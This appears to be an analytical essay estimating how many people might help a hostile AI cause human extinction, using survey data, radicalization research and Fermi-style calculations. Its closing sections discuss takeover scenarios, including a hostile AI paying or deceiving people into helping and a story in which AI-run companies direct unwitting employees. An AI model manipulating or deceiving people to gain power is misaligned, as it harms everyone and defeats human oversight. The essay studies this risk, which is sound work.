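People who sincerely call extinction good may be picturing a quiet end through falling births. A survey on political violence shows how much answers can depend on what people picture. Ryan Kennedy, a researcher at Ohio State University, used AI to ask respondents follow-up questions about their views, according to *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) from the university's democracy institute, IDEA. TribLive reports that almost 15 per cent said violence could sometimes be justified, but only about 3 per cent had the present-day United States in mind. Many were thinking of the American Revolution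 or the French Resistance. About four fifths of the apparent support therefore came from people who answered sincerely but had other situations in mind. No published survey appears to have asked people who call extinction good whether they would still say so if it meant their own children being killed.

The share who would accept a hostile AI as the cause of extinction could be high, since someone who accepts the violent death of everyone they love may not care what causes it. It could also be low, because environmentalists would have reason to oppose such an AI, and so would successionists who want a worthy successor.

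Most people have no access to anything an AI would need. The share who do might be larger or smaller among people willing to help an AI than among everyone else. *Militancy in the military* offers a little related evidence. It found that Americans with a military background were no more or less willing than others to use political violence, so skill and willingness seem roughly independent in that case. They may not be in the AI industry, where some people openly approve of AI replacing humanity.

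### Why most people with extreme opinions never act

The best evidence on the step from opinion to action comes from research on terrorism. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes opinions and actions as two separate pyramids, each with many people at the bottom and few at the top.

| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal moral duty to use violence for the cause | Attacks civilians |
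| Third | Thinks that violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Second | Believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Supports the cause by legal means |
| Bottom | Does not care about the cause | Does nothing |

People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high position in one does not imply a high position in the other. At least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain told pollsters that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. That is tens of thousands of people, but McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that perhaps hundreds had taken part in jihadist violence. They conclude that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a systematic review, also puts the share who act at less than 1 per cent.

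Someone who calls extinction good has reached only the second level of the opinion pyramid, because respondents weren't asked whether anyone would be justified in causing it. They may therefore be less likely to act than people who already justify violence.

The ratio of acts to opinions varies enormously. In *QAnon*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) compare American Muslims who hold the most radical opinion about jihad with Americans who share a central belief of QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a Satanic cabal of child abusers controls politics and the media. The table adds a comparison from their 2017 article on suicide, where both the thought and the act concern the person's own life.

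| Thought or opinion | People who have it | People who acted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts (college students) | 45% | 5% attempted suicide | 1 in 9 |
| Jihad is a personal moral duty (American Muslims) | 75,000 | Fewer than 100 had links to terrorism in 2016–2018 | Less than 1 in 750 |
| The central QAnon belief (American adults) | 36 million | 56 had committed a crime for the cause by February 2021 | 1 in 640,000 |

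These ratios are rough. The 75,000 is meant to be 3 per cent of 2.15 million adult Muslims, but that would be 64,500. One of the polls behind the 3 per cent had only 211 respondents, so about six people gave the radical answer, and most of those answers could have come from a few careless respondents. The 36 million is also too low, since 17 per cent of American adults would be more than 40 million.

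The counts of people who acted have problems too. They include only known cases over a short period. The figure of 56, which Moskalenko and McCauley took from a report by Jensen and Kane, dates from seven weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, when investigators were still identifying participants. Some offenders may have acted for reasons other than their beliefs.

False positives make the gap between opinion and action look wider than it is. If 90 per cent of the 75,000 didn't hold the view they ticked, fewer than 100 of the remaining 7,500 acted, a share that could be as high as 1 in 75. The first step in the chain of shares already removes people who don't mean their answer, so applying the ratio of 1 in 750 after it removes some of them twice.

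### What people say they are willing to do

Asking people whether they would act comes closer to measuring action than asking their opinion, but there is still a large gap between saying they would act and acting. For *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,248 American adults from the same randomly recruited panel. They found that 35.6 per cent thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political goals, such as stopping police violence or protecting animals. Only 1.8 per cent said they would be very or completely willing to kill someone for a political goal in a situation where they thought violence was justified. So at most about 5 per cent of those who thought violence was usually or always justified for some goal were that willing to kill (1.8 ÷ 35.6).

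Multiplying 1.8 per cent by the population gives 4.8 million people. Far fewer Americans than that ever commit a political killing. Some of the 1.8 per cent are probably false positives. Two of the four possible answers counted as very or completely willing, so if 1 per cent of the panel clicked at random, they would account for about half a percentage point of the 1.8 per cent.

The answers about particular victims also look suspiciously similar. Wintemute and colleagues asked about violence against nine kinds of people, including police officers, election workers and people of another religion, and for each kind between 1.5 and 2.3 per cent of respondents were very or completely willing to use it. A small group of people who would attack anyone could produce this pattern, but so could people who give the same answer to every question.

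Researchers differ in how much weight they give to stated attitudes. McCauley and Moskalenko cite a 1969 review that concluded that attitudes are usually unrelated, or only slightly related, to what people do. Wintemute and colleagues regard the link between attitudes and violence as well established, but stress that a willing person may never act, for instance because friends or relatives talk them out of it. Both could be right, because people who say they would kill may be a hundred times as likely to do so as other people and still almost never do it.

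### Why imaginary buttons help little

Researchers could instead ask people to make an imaginary choice about mass death. In *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), an online poll of 1,112 American citizens, YouGov asked a random half of respondents to imagine that everyone in the world had to press a red or a blue button in private. If more than half pressed blue, everyone would survive. If fewer than half did, only those who pressed red would survive. The other respondents were given the same choice with yellow instead of blue and purple instead of red.

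| Version | Chose the button that saves everyone if most people press it | Chose the button that always protects the person who presses it | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or red | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Yellow or purple | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The 19 per cent who chose red were not necessarily willing to let half the world die. Anyone who presses red is safe, and if everyone pressed red, everyone would live. People may choose red because they don't trust strangers to press blue, or because they expect everyone else to notice that red is safe. People who choose blue may trust others, or want to protect those who will press blue whatever happens. The poll is about trust and survival, and neither button would serve someone who wants humanity to die out, because whenever the blue side loses, more than half of humanity has pressed red and survives.

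The colours may also have influenced some answers. Among Republicans, whose party colour is red, 49 per cent chose blue in one version and 63 per cent chose yellow in the other. Each group had only about 160 Republicans, so the difference is roughly as large as its margin of error.

Asking people whether they would press a button that ended humanity would measure the attitude more directly, but it would still be weak evidence of how they would act. A respondent answers in a few seconds, alone and without consequences. Actually helping an AI to kill everyone would probably involve many decisions over days or months, and the person could change their mind at any of them. A question about giving such help would also tempt people who enjoy giving shocking answers. Measured support for political violence fell sharply when Westwood and colleagues described a particular attack, and it might fall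 further for a real act, which is more specific than any description.

### A high estimate and a low one

The next table works through the five steps twice. The shares are assumptions, chosen to show how far apart two defensible estimates can be.

| Step | High share | People left | Low share | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that extinction would be good | | 17,750,000 | | 17,750,000 |
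| Mean the answer | 80% | 14,200,000 | 20% | 3,550,000 |
| Accept a violent end, including for themselves and their family | 50% | 7,100,000 | 10% | 355,000 |
| Accept a hostile AI as the cause | 50% | 3,550,000 | 10% | 35,500 |
| Would act | 1% | 35,500 | 0.01% | 3.6 |
| Could matter | 10% | 3,550 | 1% | 0.04 |

The high estimate of the share of people who meant their answer assumes that about 4 per cent of respondents clicked at random, and the low estimate assumes 16 per cent. For the share who would act on it, the high estimate is the 1 per cent suggested by research on terrorism, and the low estimate lies between the ratios for jihad and QAnon. The other shares are guesses without supporting data.

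The two estimates are 3,550 people and 0.04 people, so the high one is 100,000 times the low one. At the low estimate, there would be about one such person in 28 countries the size of the United States.

That factor of 100,000 is the product of the gaps at each step:

4 × 5 × 5 × 100 × 10 = 100,000.

A perfect survey of how many people mean their answer would remove only the factor of 4, leaving estimates that differ by a factor of 25,000. Future surveys could also ask about a violent end and a hostile AI. If they settled both of those shares as well, the estimates would still differ by a factor of 1,000, because questionnaires can't measure whether people would act or whether their help would matter.

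The true number could fall outside the range between these two results. The share who would act could be above 1 per cent, since the figures on suicide suggest that more than 1 per cent of people with some kinds of thoughts act on them. A long chain of steps also tends to produce a small number, because each step multiplies the estimate by another share, and anyone who is unsure about a step can assign it a low one. The steps could also be much more closely linked than the low estimate assumes. Perhaps nearly everyone who accepts a violent end would also accept an AI as its cause.

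The chain also starts only with people who said extinction would be "good". In the two American surveys, 3.9 times as many people said it would be neither good nor bad. If each of them were a tenth as likely to belong to the pool as someone who said "good", they would add 39 per cent to it. People who welcome extinction but hide it would add more.

### A few people could be enough

A tiny share is not reassuring if a handful of capable people could change the outcome, as they do in one of the stories by Critch and Tsimerman. If an AI needed only one person in the right job, it would not matter whether there were 35 possible allies or 3,500.

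The chance that at least one such person exists can be high even when the expected number is low. If the expected number is λ, and people enter the pool independently of one another, the chance is

1 − e^(−λ).

With the low American estimate of 0.0355 people, the chance that at least one person would be both willing and able to help is 3.5 per cent. The world has about 22 times as many adults as the United States. If the same shares applied everywhere, which nobody knows, the expected number worldwide would be about 0.8, and the chance of at least one such person would be about 55 per cent, even on these very sceptical assumptions.

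The share of people who acted on their opinions in the past may also be a poor guide to the future. McCauley and Moskalenko describe Humam al-Balawi, who called for jihad on the internet for months but took no violent action until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then carried out a suicide attack on a CIA base in Afghanistan. They suggest that means and opportunity may be better than motives at explaining why so few people with radical opinions act. If a capable AI supplied the means and opportunity, the share who acted could be higher than for any earlier cause.

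These are good reasons to worry about small numbers, but they make the 7 per cent figure less useful. If one person is enough, it hardly matters whether 3 or 7 per cent of the public call extinction good. And an AI able to find a rare sympathiser might have an easier time paying or deceiving someone with no sympathy for extinction.

A small number of possible allies does not justify treating everyone who calls extinction good as a threat. Moskalenko and McCauley argue that policing opinions instead of actions exaggerates a threat a hundredfold, and can create the grievances that lead people to act. A successful attack here could do far more damage than ordinary terrorism, but nearly everyone under suspicion would still be harmless. An inflated number may also do harm. McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, call for more attention to how perceptions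 of public opinion can encourage or discourage political violence. A headline saying that 18 million Americans would side with a hostile AI would be false, and might make that position look more normal than it is.

### Why a survey cannot detect very rare people

Suppose that researchers tried to skip the chain and asked people directly whether they would help a hostile AI to end humanity. If nobody said yes, the result would still be compatible with a small share of helpers, because the survey could have missed them by chance. If the true share is p, the chance that a random sample of n people contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a share of 1 in 100,000 or more with 95 per cent confidence, the sample has to be large enough that

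(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives an n of about 300,000. In general, a survey with no yes answers rules out shares above about 3/n.

| Respondents, with nobody saying yes | Largest share that remains plausible | Number of American adults |
|---|---|---|
| 436 (the American surveys on extinction) | 1 in 145 | 1.8 million |
| 8,248 (the survey on political violence) | 1 in 2,750 | 97,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,670 |

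A survey of 300,000 people would cost a great deal, and even if it found no potential helpers, it could not rule out as many as 2,670 in the population, not far below the high estimate of 3,550. Even that limit holds only if everyone answers honestly. If half of the real helpers hid their intentions, researchers would need 600,000 respondents to reach the same conclusion.

In practice, some people would say yes through carelessness or as a joke. If 1 per cent of respondents did so, a survey of 300,000 would record about 3,000 false positives. If the true share of helpers were 1 in 100,000, the sample would include only about 3, so about 999 of every 1,000 people who said yes would be harmless. The survey would be useless for estimating how many helpers there are, and using it to identify them would mostly pick out harmless people.

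Subtracting the false positives would not solve the problem. Even if researchers knew that the error rate was exactly 1 per cent, the number of false positives would vary by chance, with a margin of error of about 107 people. Three extra yes answers would be invisible. For the real helpers to exceed the margin of error, the sample would have to satisfy

n/100,000 > 1.96 × √(n × 0.01 × 0.99),

which requires about 380 million respondents, more than the entire adult population of the United States.

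Asking twice helps only if the errors are independent. If they are, 1 per cent of 1 per cent of respondents, or 30 people out of 300,000, would wrongly say yes both times, which is still ten times the number of real helpers. People who answer as a joke will usually repeat the joke, so the true number of false positives would be higher.

### People who would help without wanting extinction

The pool also includes only some of the possible helpers. McCauley and Moskalenko found that many people join in political violence without holding radical ideas. Some follow a friend or relative, and others want revenge, status or an escape from their own problems. Someone might similarly help a hostile AI for money, out of fear, or out of loyalty to a person or company already working with it. Such a person may know the AI is dangerous and still hope humanity will survive.

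Others might not know that they were helping. Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which two AI systems eventually take over much of the world. Some companies in the story are already run by AI, and their employees spend most of their time carrying out its instructions. The instructions are kind and helpful in tone, and the work is legal. An employee of such a company could sincerely tell a pollster that human extinction would be bad and still carry out the AI's instructions.
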